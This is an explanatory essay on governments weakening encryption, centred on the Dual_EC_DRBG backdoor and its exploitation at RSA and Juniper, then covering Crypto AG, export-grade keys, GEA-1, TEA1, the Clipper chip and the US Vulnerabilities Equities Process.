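- Does AI safety resemble cryptography? Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may well call for an attacker's skills, which favours the agencies that have them. The conflict of interest carries over only if those agencies also gain from leaving some of the dangers in place.

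## Dual_EC_DRBG: a random-number standard with a hidden key

Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-documented case of an encryption standard that an intelligence agency may have weakened on purpose. The NSA designed it as a method of generating random numbers, and NIST published it in June 2006. Engineers usually call it Dual EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output, and strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the NSA did.

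### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a phone connects to a bank's website, the phone and the bank's server each generate a large secret number, which they use to agree on a secret key for that visit. An eavesdropper who could guess either number could compute the key and read everything sent, however strong the encryption was.

Computers are bad at producing random numbers because they only follow instructions. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the usual remedy, in which a computer collects a little physical randomness and stretches it into as many numbers as it needs, using an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one.

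Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute every later output. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, each side sends some random numbers unencrypted at the start of a connection and uses others to make its keys. If the generator is sound, an eavesdropper who sees the public numbers learns nothing about the secret ones.

### How the hidden key works

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP. The notation x(sP) means the x-coordinate of sP.

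The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From a state s, the generator computes:

output = x(sQ), with 16 bits dropped

next state = x(sP)

For any such pair of points there is some number d for which P = dQ. Somebody who creates the two points together can choose d in advance. Anyone else would have to solve the problem that keeps elliptic-curve encryption secure. A person who knows d and sees one full output can find the next state as follows:

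1. Try every possible value of the 16 missing bits. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536.
2. For each candidate, use the curve's equation to find the point with that x-coordinate. The right candidate gives sQ. (The equation allows two points, but both lead to the same answer.)
3. Multiply the point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the x-coordinate of the result is the next state.
4. Predict the following output from that state, and compare it with something the generator really produced. A wrong candidate will fail.

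A toy version replaces the points with powers modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let q = 2 and let the secret d be 7. Then p is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13. Both p and q are public. From state 8, the generator outputs the remainder of 2⁸ = 256, which is 3, and moves to the remainder of 13⁸, which is 2.

An eavesdropper sees only the 3. If she knows d, she can compute 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2, the new state. She can then predict that the next output will be 2² = 4. This works because raising 2 to the 8th power and then the 7th gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. Anyone could find d in this toy example by trying a handful of exponents, but the real curve has roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

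Dropping more bits would have defeated the attack. Dual EC releases 30 of the 32 bytes in the x-coordinate, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of one company's use of the generator, estimates that an attacker needs at least 26.

### How it became a standard

The NSA and NIST developed Dual EC largely out of public view, in a banking-industry committee under the American National Standards Institute. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, described this process in a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. Government employees did most of the work, and academics had trouble seeing the committee's documents.

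ISO, the international standards body, also included Dual EC in a random-number standard it adopted in 2005. Its 2003 draft did not contain the generator, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved that draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and its constants.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knows that private key can use the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could have come from a public procedure instead, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later said he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

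Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor in a patent application in January 2005, along with ways to avoid it. The US patent office referred the application to the Defense Department, so according to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA knew of the problem by April 2005 at the latest. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also raised it with the banking committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them needed to pass government certification.

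Kelsey said the obvious remedy was to replace both points with ones anybody could check. The usual method starts from a published seed, scrambles it with a standard function and turns the result into a point. Nobody can arrange to know d this way, because nobody can make the function produce a chosen result. But at least one company had already built products with the original points, and the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". The committee kept the NSA's points and let users generate their own by the safe method.

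NIST put the same option in an appendix. But the standard advised against using other points, and its certification rules required the NSA's points, so a company selling to the government had good reason to ignore the appendix. As far as NIST knows, nobody used the safe method.

Outsiders also found an ordinary defect. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that the generator's output was measurably biased, like a slightly loaded die. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, at Eindhoven, improved his attack in May and saw no reason to use the generator. The natural fix was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

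Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow announced the possible backdoor in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. That November, Schneier told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007). But he was puzzled, because the generator was about a thousand times slower than the standard's other three, so he doubted that anyone would choose it, and because as a trapdoor it was "public, and rather obvious". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers, and it left the generator in the standard.

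A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor easier to use. The 2006 version let software mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request, which stopped an eavesdropper who had seen only one output from following the generator past that point. The revision added another update of the state before the extra input went in, so someone with d could recover the updated state and then only had to guess the input. NIST said the revision was meant to protect past outputs if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without repairing the backdoor. They do not show who proposed the revision or why.

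### Bullrun and the RSA contract

By the end of 2007, most cryptographers thought Dual EC was dead. On 5 September 2013, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about Bullrun, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption, and the related SIGINT Enabling Project. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard, and one memo called the effort to get it accepted "a challenge in finesse". The Times did not name Dual EC, but it said two Microsoft cryptographers had found the weakness in 2007, which fits no other standard.

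According to NIST's certification list, dozens of commercial software libraries then included the generator. In most of them it was only an option, but it was the default in BSAFE, a toolkit from the company RSA that other firms built into their products.

Citing two unnamed people familiar with the contract, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance. "They did not show their true hand," said one person briefed on the deal. The NSA declined to comment.

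RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products, or entering any contract with the intention of weakening them. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption, and that after 2007 it had relied on NIST to judge the concerns. It did not mention the $10 million, and said it never discusses the details of customers' contracts.

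These accounts are compatible, because RSA could have taken the money in good faith, and its denial covers what it knew and intended but does not dispute the payment. Relying on NIST was a weak safeguard, however, because NIST was relying on the NSA. Kelsey raised this problem on a closing slide with the words "Transitive trust?" RSA had also made the generator its default two years before NIST approved it, and kept it as the default for six years after the public warning. According to Princeton's CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA changed the default only after NIST acted in September 2013.

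RSA's executive chairman defended the company's relationship with the NSA in February 2014. ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) quotes him as saying that their work together had been "a matter of public record for nearly a decade". He referred to the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, whose reputation critics feared the agency's spying side could exploit.

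### What an attack would cost

Richard George, a former technical director of that directorate, dismissed the practical danger in a May 2014 talk. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the secrets in real life, and that "No one has done it yet."

A research team had in fact posted such a demonstration the month before. Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, took software libraries that offered Dual EC and replaced the standard's points with a pair for which they knew d. They then played the eavesdropper on TLS connections and recovered the plain text. The cost depended on how many consecutive bytes of output each library revealed. These are their worst-case times on a small cluster of 16 processors:

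| Library | What the attacker had to guess | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 bits | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections seen | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection seen | 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | 16 bits and the microsecond of the request | 83 minutes |

The OpenSSL figure assumes that the attacker already knows two other values, and the time doubles for each additional unknown bit. OpenSSL had needed the repair because its version of Dual EC failed its self-test, so probably nobody had ever used that version. The BSAFE results matter more, because BSAFE used Dual EC by default. With about 1,000 processors, most of the attacks would have finished within a minute. An eavesdropper could also record traffic and decrypt it years later.

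The experiments show what a holder of d could do, but the researchers had to supply their own value of d, so the results do not show that the NSA held one.

Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS, would have made attacks on Dual EC faster. TLS normally reveals 28 bytes of a random value, slightly less than a full Dual EC output. Extended Random would have revealed at least 32, reducing an attack on Dual EC with the standard curve from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. The Defense Department requested and paid for the proposal, and an NSA employee co-wrote it in 2008. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) suggests that the NSA either wrongly believed that longer values improved security or wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The proposal never became a standard, although BSAFE included it as an option.

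### How intruders took over Juniper's version

In 2008 Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software in its NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks. Juniper used its own point instead of the NSA's Q and has never explained how it generated that point.

Four people, including a former senior US intelligence official, said the Defense Department had insisted on Dual EC, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, but the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the generator. Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper had told a researcher in 2016 that Dual EC was a "customer requirement". The Pentagon would not discuss the matter.

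Juniper said in 2013 that customers were safe because ScreenOS fed the output of Dual EC into a second, trusted generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reports that the second generator never ran. The two routines shared a counter, and Dual EC always left it at 32, the value that marked the second routine's work as finished, so the software output raw Dual EC data. The 2008 release that introduced this flaw also lengthened the random values that the firewall sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper everything needed for the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes, but it is unknown whether they did so by accident.

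In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with another point. They also updated a built-in test so that it would still pass, and changed almost nothing else. Juniper shipped the intruders' version to customers for more than three years. If the intruders had created their point with a matching d, as they presumably had, they could decrypt VPN traffic from any firewall running that version. They later added a master password. Juniper found both changes in December 2015.

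The researchers confirmed the weakness by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting three differently configured VPN connections, using only the traffic from each one. Juniper's first fix just restored its original Q. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until after the press had covered the research.

Nobody has officially identified the intruders. Juniper told Congress in 2020 that they appeared to be a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". Bloomberg named a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

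### A test of "nobody but us"

On the mathematics alone, Dual EC is close to an ideal "nobody but us" weakness. Even a rival with Hayden's four acres of supercomputers would need d to exploit it, and finding d would mean breaking elliptic-curve encryption in general. An agency that guarded d well could reasonably have estimated the chance of rediscovery as near zero.

The intruders at Juniper replaced the generator's constant Q with one whose d they knew, so they did not need to find anyone else's. In the retention rule, p must therefore include the chance that somebody takes over a weakness, as well as the chance that somebody finds or steals the secret needed to exploit it. An agency that estimated p only from the difficulty of computing d would have set it much too low.

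It is less clear how much Dual EC contributed to the harm. Juniper's general counsel told Senator Ron Wyden that the generator had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, Matthew Green, one of the researchers, said this was technically true because the hackers had not used Dual EC to get in. People who could alter Juniper's software might also have planted some other backdoor. Dual EC probably helped them mainly to stay hidden. They had to replace little more than a constant, and no test of the output could reveal the difference. A sound generator would probably have required larger changes, which reviewers could more easily notice.

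Bloomberg found that no victims other than Juniper had come to light, so nobody can quantify the damage. Because Juniper used its own Q, the public also does not know whether the NSA could ever read this traffic. The case shows that outsiders can take over a design like Dual EC, which weakens the "nobody but us" argument, but it does not show that they took over a working NSA operation.

The NSA apparently learned some lessons. Three former senior intelligence figures told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before seeking a backdoor, and arrange some kind of warning in case an adversary discovers and manipulates the backdoor. The agency would not describe the new rules. In 2018 it told Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper affair, but it later said it could not find the report.

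### What is known about intent

Several facts about the NSA's role are well established. NIST's records and staff confirm that the NSA supplied the generator and its points. According to Johnson's email, the NSA rejected a public way of generating Q and told him not to discuss it. The NSA knew by 2005 that whoever had made the points might hold a key, but it still wanted to keep them. The leaked budget document for the SIGINT Enabling Project shows that the agency was paying to make commercial encryption exploitable.

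The report of the RSA payment relies on anonymous sources, though RSA has not disputed the payment. The claim that the NSA engineered the weakness relies partly on memos that reporters described but did not publish in full. No public document shows that the NSA kept d or ever used it to decrypt anything.

George offered an innocent explanation in his 2014 talk. He said the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own purposes and so needed it in the standard. He also said the agency expected nobody else to use something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to choose different parameters. This fits the NSA's request that existing devices be able to pass certification. It also answers Schneier's question about why anybody would plant such an obvious trapdoor.

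But the NSA had no reason to pay RSA to make the generator the default if it expected nobody else to use it. If it was willing to accept other parameters, it is hard to see why it silenced Johnson, or why the certification rules excluded them. Government use of Dual EC doesn't show that the NSA thought it sound either, because an agency that held d would have no reason to fear its own key. The NSA could have dispelled most of the suspicion with little effort by generating Q from a published seed.

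Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, gave the fullest reply from the agency's side in the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He called the failure to drop Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable", and said that the cost to the Defense Department of deploying a replacement had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting the algorithm. He also defended its origins, noting that it was one of four generators in the standard, that it was neither required nor the default, and that researchers had openly studied the trapdoor concerns in 2007.

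Dual EC was not NIST's default generator, but it was RSA's. The public study in 2007 came a year after NIST published the standard and at least two years after people in the banking committee privately raised the same concern. Wertheimer apologised for continuing to support the generator, not for proposing it, and he neither admitted nor denied that the NSA held d. *Le Monde* nevertheless reported his article as an admission, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*. The NSA said that he submitted the article after retiring, so it may not have been an official statement.

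Deliberate sabotage is the best explanation of this record. An innocent explanation requires a series of separate coincidences, each of which made the generator easier to exploit or more widely used. Whether the NSA kept the key, and what it did with it, remains unproven. Those questions matter for judging how much intelligence the agency gained, but less for deciding whether it should have had such influence over a civilian standard.

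### NIST's withdrawal and reforms

NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC in September 2013, within days of the news reports. It removed the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST later told Bloomberg that it "no longer had full trust" in the assumptions behind the generator's security. Its view of the NSA had changed, although the mathematics had been the same since 2007.

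In a later talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey blamed four failings. First, NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and depended on the NSA for it. In one early draft, Kelsey had asked "one of the NSA guys" to check a passage on Dual EC's security because it was beyond his competence. Second, the small group of editors had ignored or played down outside criticism. Third, Dual EC had an advocate on the banking committee, which also wanted existing products to comply. Fourth, NIST's records were so poor that its staff later struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

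NIST hired more cryptographers and changed how it writes standards. It now credits NSA co-authors, whereas the 2006 standard listed only two NIST employees. Algorithms from the NSA must go through public review. NIST also promised to publicly answer every comment on a draft, review its standards regularly and let people appeal if it breaks its own procedures. In 2014 it released emails, meeting notes and other records from the Dual EC years, along with its memorandum of understanding with the NSA.

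Suspicion had also spread to other standards. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* reports that the cryptographer Ron Rivest, one of the outside reviewers, wanted NIST to change its digital-signature standard because it relied on curves that the NSA had chosen without explaining how. NIST replied that it knew of no attacks on those curves when software used them correctly, but agreed to re-examine them.

These reforms would have made it harder for Dual EC to become a standard. Readers in 2006 would have known that the NSA had designed it, and Gjøsteen's objections would have needed a public answer. But openness alone was not enough, since the field knew about the possible backdoor for six years before NIST acted, even though NIST had the legal power and technical means to replace Q in an afternoon. Kelsey judged that the procedural changes "might help, but mostly they're not enough". He put more hope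 in independent expertise, a changed culture at NIST and a willingness to treat insider attacks on standards as a real threat.

Experts from other countries had also become less willing to defer to the NSA. In 2017, a group including specialists from Germany, Japan and Israel made the agency drop all but the strongest versions of two encryption techniques it wanted as global standards (Menn, 2017, *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*).

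## Other cases of encryption weakened by governments

Dual_EC_DRBG is one of several cases in which a government made encryption easier to break. Since the 1950s, governments have secretly bought a manufacturer of encryption equipment, legally limited the strength of exported encryption products, and pushed standards bodies towards ciphers weaker than their key lengths implied. The US government also openly proposed an encryption chip with a spare key for the police. In several of these cases, the weakness affected people its designers had not meant to target.

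### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it. Miller worked from both agencies' internal histories, so there is no real doubt about their intent.

The arrangement began over dinner in 1951, when the founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had pointed out that such a circuit could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The CIA and the Germans bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones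 for the rest. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article, quotes the owners' requirement that a rigged cipher be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found the weakness, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, said the agency could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages. In 1982 the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's machines during the Falklands War. Inman told Miller that he had no qualms about the operation.

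His case is strong partly because the company could choose who got the weak machines. In the late 1970s or soon after, Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, designed a cipher so good that the NSA feared it would be unreadable. Fifty machines had the cipher before executives noticed, and the company sold those to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, while the American targets included NATO members such as Italy and Spain, to the Germans' dismay. The operation also harmed employees who knew nothing about it, such as the salesman Hans Buehler, whom Iran jailed for nine months in 1992. Several South American dictatorships used the machines while they were jointly hunting down and killing their opponents. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020)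 raises the question of how much American officials knew about the killings.

Other countries learned to exploit the machines. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) reports that the Germans shared details of the rigged ciphers with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, and that a Dutch specialist explained Argentina's machines to GCHQ during the Falklands War. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service began to uncover the secret in 1993 and set out to break the weak machines itself. When the Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG, the service told them it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind the company. *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, concluded that the service had put spying and its relations with the Americans above law enforcement, and had no authority to do so.

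All of these were friendly services, and no public evidence shows that an adversary did the same. Still, at least six governments besides the two owners learned how to use the weakness, so it was not one that "nobody but us" could exploit.

The NSA also targeted a commercial product. In the early 1980s, a small Dutch company put the Data Encryption Standard, the US federal cipher, into a pocket messaging device called the PX-1000. According to Argos' *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices*, the electronics company Philips took the device off the market at the NSA's urging and replaced it with a version with 32-bit instead of 64-bit strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so a search that took a year on the original would take less than a second on the replacement. Jacobs writes that the NSA paid Philips tens of millions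 of dollars, far more than RSA reportedly received for making Dual EC its default.

The United States also wanted a rigged Philips encryption machine for Turkey, another NATO member. It worked through the Dutch authority for communications security, which normally protected communications. That authority arranged the sabotage and hid it from the Dutch codebreakers for several years. So making a separate organisation responsible for defence, as critics of the NSA propose, does not guarantee that it will refuse to weaken a product.

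### Export-grade keys, FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s the United States restricted encryption openly, by law. Companies could freely export software only if its encryption was weak. Browsers and web servers therefore included an "export-grade" mode for foreign users, which set up connections with 512-bit keys. Keys of this type have to be much longer than those of an ordinary cipher, so 512 bits was weak even then. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but a lot of software kept the old mode.

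In 2015 researchers announced two attacks that exploited this. Both required the attacker to intercept and alter the opening messages between a browser and a website. In FREAK, the attacker requested an export-grade key from the server, and a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had requested a strong one. Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, the key-agreement method that relies on shared primes.

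In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues describe a week-long computation on a single 512-bit prime that let them break individual connections in about a minute each. Roughly 80 percent of the servers vulnerable to the Logjam attack used that prime, so the computation exposed 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular. David Adrian later told Threatpost that the share of servers accepting 512-bit keys had fallen to about 1 percent.

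The US government wanted weak encryption for foreigners and strong encryption for Americans. Fifteen years after it gave up the policy, an attacker could still make an American's browser use the weak encryption meant for foreigners. Karthik Bhargavan, who helped discover one such attack, Logjam, wrote on a slide, "Obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". According to Threatpost, such attacks were probably beyond all but advanced attackers, and no public evidence shows that anyone used them for spying or theft.

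### GEA-1 and TEA1

Export rules also shaped two European ciphers, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry standards body, kept both designs secret.

GEA-1 dates from 1998 and protected data on 2G mobile phones, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection. The cipher turns a 64-bit key into starting values for three registers, which together generate the stream of bits that hides the data. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) analyses the design, which came from an anonymous source. It shows that two of the registers together have only 2⁴⁰ possible starting values, when they should have close to 2⁶⁴. An attacker who has seen 65 bits of the stream can try them all on ordinary hardware, which makes the cipher about 17 million times easier to break than its key length suggests.

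To see whether this could have been an accident, the researchers generated a million random alternatives to the two registers, and none lost nearly as much strength. ETSI's requirements had said that the cipher must be "generally exportable", and French rules at the time relaxed controls on encryption that someone could break in 2⁴⁰ attempts. According to Techdirt's *Researchers* (2021), ETSI later admitted that the cipher contained a weakness and said the export rules had not allowed anything stronger.

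Long before that admission, in 2011, two researchers broke GEA-1 live on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. ETSI banned the cipher from new phones in 2013. Yet every phone that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported it, including an iPhone from 2018. No network in a survey of 100 operators was using GEA-1 by then. But an attacker with a fake base station could make some phones reuse an earlier key with GEA-1, then work out the key and decrypt a previous session that a stronger cipher had protected.

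TEA1 is a cipher in TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI developed in the 1990s for police, emergency services and industry. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted TETRA's secret ciphers from a radio they had bought online and published the first thorough public analysis of the standard, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but the software feeds the key's ten bytes, one at a time, into a register that holds only four (Crypto Museum). That leaves 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute.

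*Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, by Zetter, reports that Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, confirmed that the group had deliberately weakened TEA1 as a condition of export. He said the group would have preferred a stronger key. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, ETSI said it had specified the standards "together with national security agencies", which it did not name.

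ETSI had one stronger cipher for Europe's emergency services and another for friendly countries elsewhere. Police and armed forces in countries such as Iran could get only TEA1, as could many industrial users. According to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, pipelines, railways and electric grids in the United States and other countries relied on TEA1 to protect signals between machines. An eavesdropper on such a network might also be able to send false commands.

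ETSI objects to the word "backdoor", arguing that everybody knew export controls applied to TEA1. Wouter Bokslag, one of the researchers, replied in Dark Reading that the word means deliberately weakening a cipher without telling the public. His argument is stronger, because a railway engineer could have known that export rules existed but had no way to learn that an 80-bit key was effectively a 32-bit one.

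The researchers told the Dutch authorities in December 2020, and the findings stayed secret until July 2023 so that users could fix their equipment. No public report identifies a victim of TEA1 or GEA-1. This is only weak evidence that nobody exploited them, because listening to a radio signal leaves no trace.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced what it called "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" (USACM, 1994). It centred on Clipper, an encryption chip that the NSA had designed with help from NIST. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that at the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with another key that the government held. Police needed a court warrant to listen.

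A year later Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype device that used the same system. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the locked copy of the key looked valid. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the chip checked this with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random values in place of the locked copy until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then have the full protection of the NSA's cipher, but police with a warrant would have no valid copy of the key to unlock.

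The flaw let criminals use the government's encryption without giving the government access, which defeated the chip's purpose, but it did not expose anybody's calls. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate the system, told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think the finding undermined Clipper. NIST also defended the design, calling it the only available technology that offered both strong security and lawful wiretaps. The project was over by 1996, according to The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip*.

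Clipper is the only case here in which the government told its citizens that it would keep a way to decrypt their communications. They could refuse to buy the chip, and an outsider found a serious flaw in it within about a year, even though the cipher was classified.

### How far the cases form a pattern

| Case | Who decided | Whom they meant to expose | Who else was exposed | Years until the public knew |
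|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA and West German intelligence, with the NSA | Foreign governments, including allies | Possibly other customers with rigged machines | 28 in part, 53 in full |
| Export-grade keys | US government | Foreign users | Americans | 0 |
| GEA-1 | ETSI, under export rules | Unclear | Mobile users, including Europeans | 23 |
| TEA1 | ETSI, with national security agencies | Users in unfriendly countries | Infrastructure in Europe and the United States | More than 25 |
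| Clipper | White House, with the NSA | Suspects, under a warrant | Nobody | 0 |

Dual EC looks like part of a long practice of governments weakening encryption. The NSA's role in Crypto AG, the PX-1000 and Clipper is well documented, but no public evidence shows that it chose the strength of GEA-1 or TEA1. Export controls also weakened encryption, but they were public policy, which people could oppose and governments eventually relaxed.

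These cases show how hard it is to limit a weakness to foreigners. Crypto AG mostly managed it by choosing which customers got which machines. Governments can't control a standard that way, because manufacturers build it into products for everyone and leave it there for decades. The officials who set export limits in the 1990s may have judged the risk to their own citizens correctly at the time, but they could not remove the weak mode from other people's software once the risk grew.

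A short key protects less every year as computers get cheaper, so p in the retention rule rises towards 1 even if nobody steals a secret or makes a discovery. Dual EC was designed more carefully in this respect, because faster computers alone would not have let an outsider exploit it.

The known intelligence benefits come almost entirely from Crypto AG. They are a good argument for rigging machines that only foreign governments will use, but they do little to justify weakening a mobile phone standard. No government has disclosed any benefit from doing that.

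Dual EC is the only one of these cases in which an agency apparently hid a weakness in a standard that its own government recommended to its own citizens. The others suggest that governments usually targeted foreigners and paid too little attention to who else would be exposed. However, these are only the cases that came to light. According to Miller, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third after the Germans left Crypto AG in 1993, and the agencies' histories give no details of either.

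## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Most software flaws are accidents, but governments can exploit them just as they can exploit weaknesses they plant. In the United States, the decision whether to disclose a flaw goes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several departments weigh the "equities", or competing interests, of spies, police, companies and the public. The process gives people outside the NSA a say, but only over flaws that are submitted to it.

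### How the American process developed

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) grew out of a 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity. A secret policy dated 16 February 2010 created an interagency review board and made the NSA's defensive directorate its secretariat. The White House did not discuss the process publicly until April 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed and exploited it, which the agency denied.

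In *Heartbleed* (2014), Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, listed the questions officials asked about a new flaw. They included how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and how likely somebody else was to find the flaw. Officials also asked whether the government could use the flaw for a short time before disclosing it, so a decision to disclose did not rule out exploiting the flaw first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartbleed* reported that officials promised a process that would routinely reveal most flaws. In *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014), the law professor Jack Goldsmith called the statement admirable but thought it implied a weaker policy than Obama's review panel had wanted.

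Agencies may not have followed the 2010 policy closely. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, said in April 2014 that the White House had "reinvigorated" the process, which suggests that it had lapsed. *On VEP* reports that more details came out after the Electronic Frontier Foundation requested the documents and sued for them. The government released a redacted copy of the policy in 2015.

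The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA, and disrupted hospitals. Days later, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the review board into law but never got out of committee. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have chaired the board and Congress would have received annual reports, but the heads of the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and national intelligence would have held four of the six permanent seats.

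That November the White House published a charter for the existing process instead. Rob Joyce, Trump's cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's elite hacking group, released it. He argued that the government needed some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Reform advocates at New America's Open Technology Institute said they appreciated the release (*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017).

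### From submission to decision

The charter applies to flaws that the government discovered after 16 February 2010 and that are not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it. The charter does not cover badly configured equipment or products designed without any security. The public text deals only with flaws that the government discovers, so it does not clearly cover a weakness that an agency planted, as the NSA probably did in Dual EC.

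A qualifying flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found it notifies the secretariat "as soon as is practicable". It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or retaining it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If an agency objects, those involved have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves.
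5. If they cannot, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets monthly. The board looks for a consensus and otherwise votes.
6. An agency with a stake in the flaw can contest the result through the National Security Council.
7. If the government decides to disclose, somebody tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. This is usually the agency that found the flaw.

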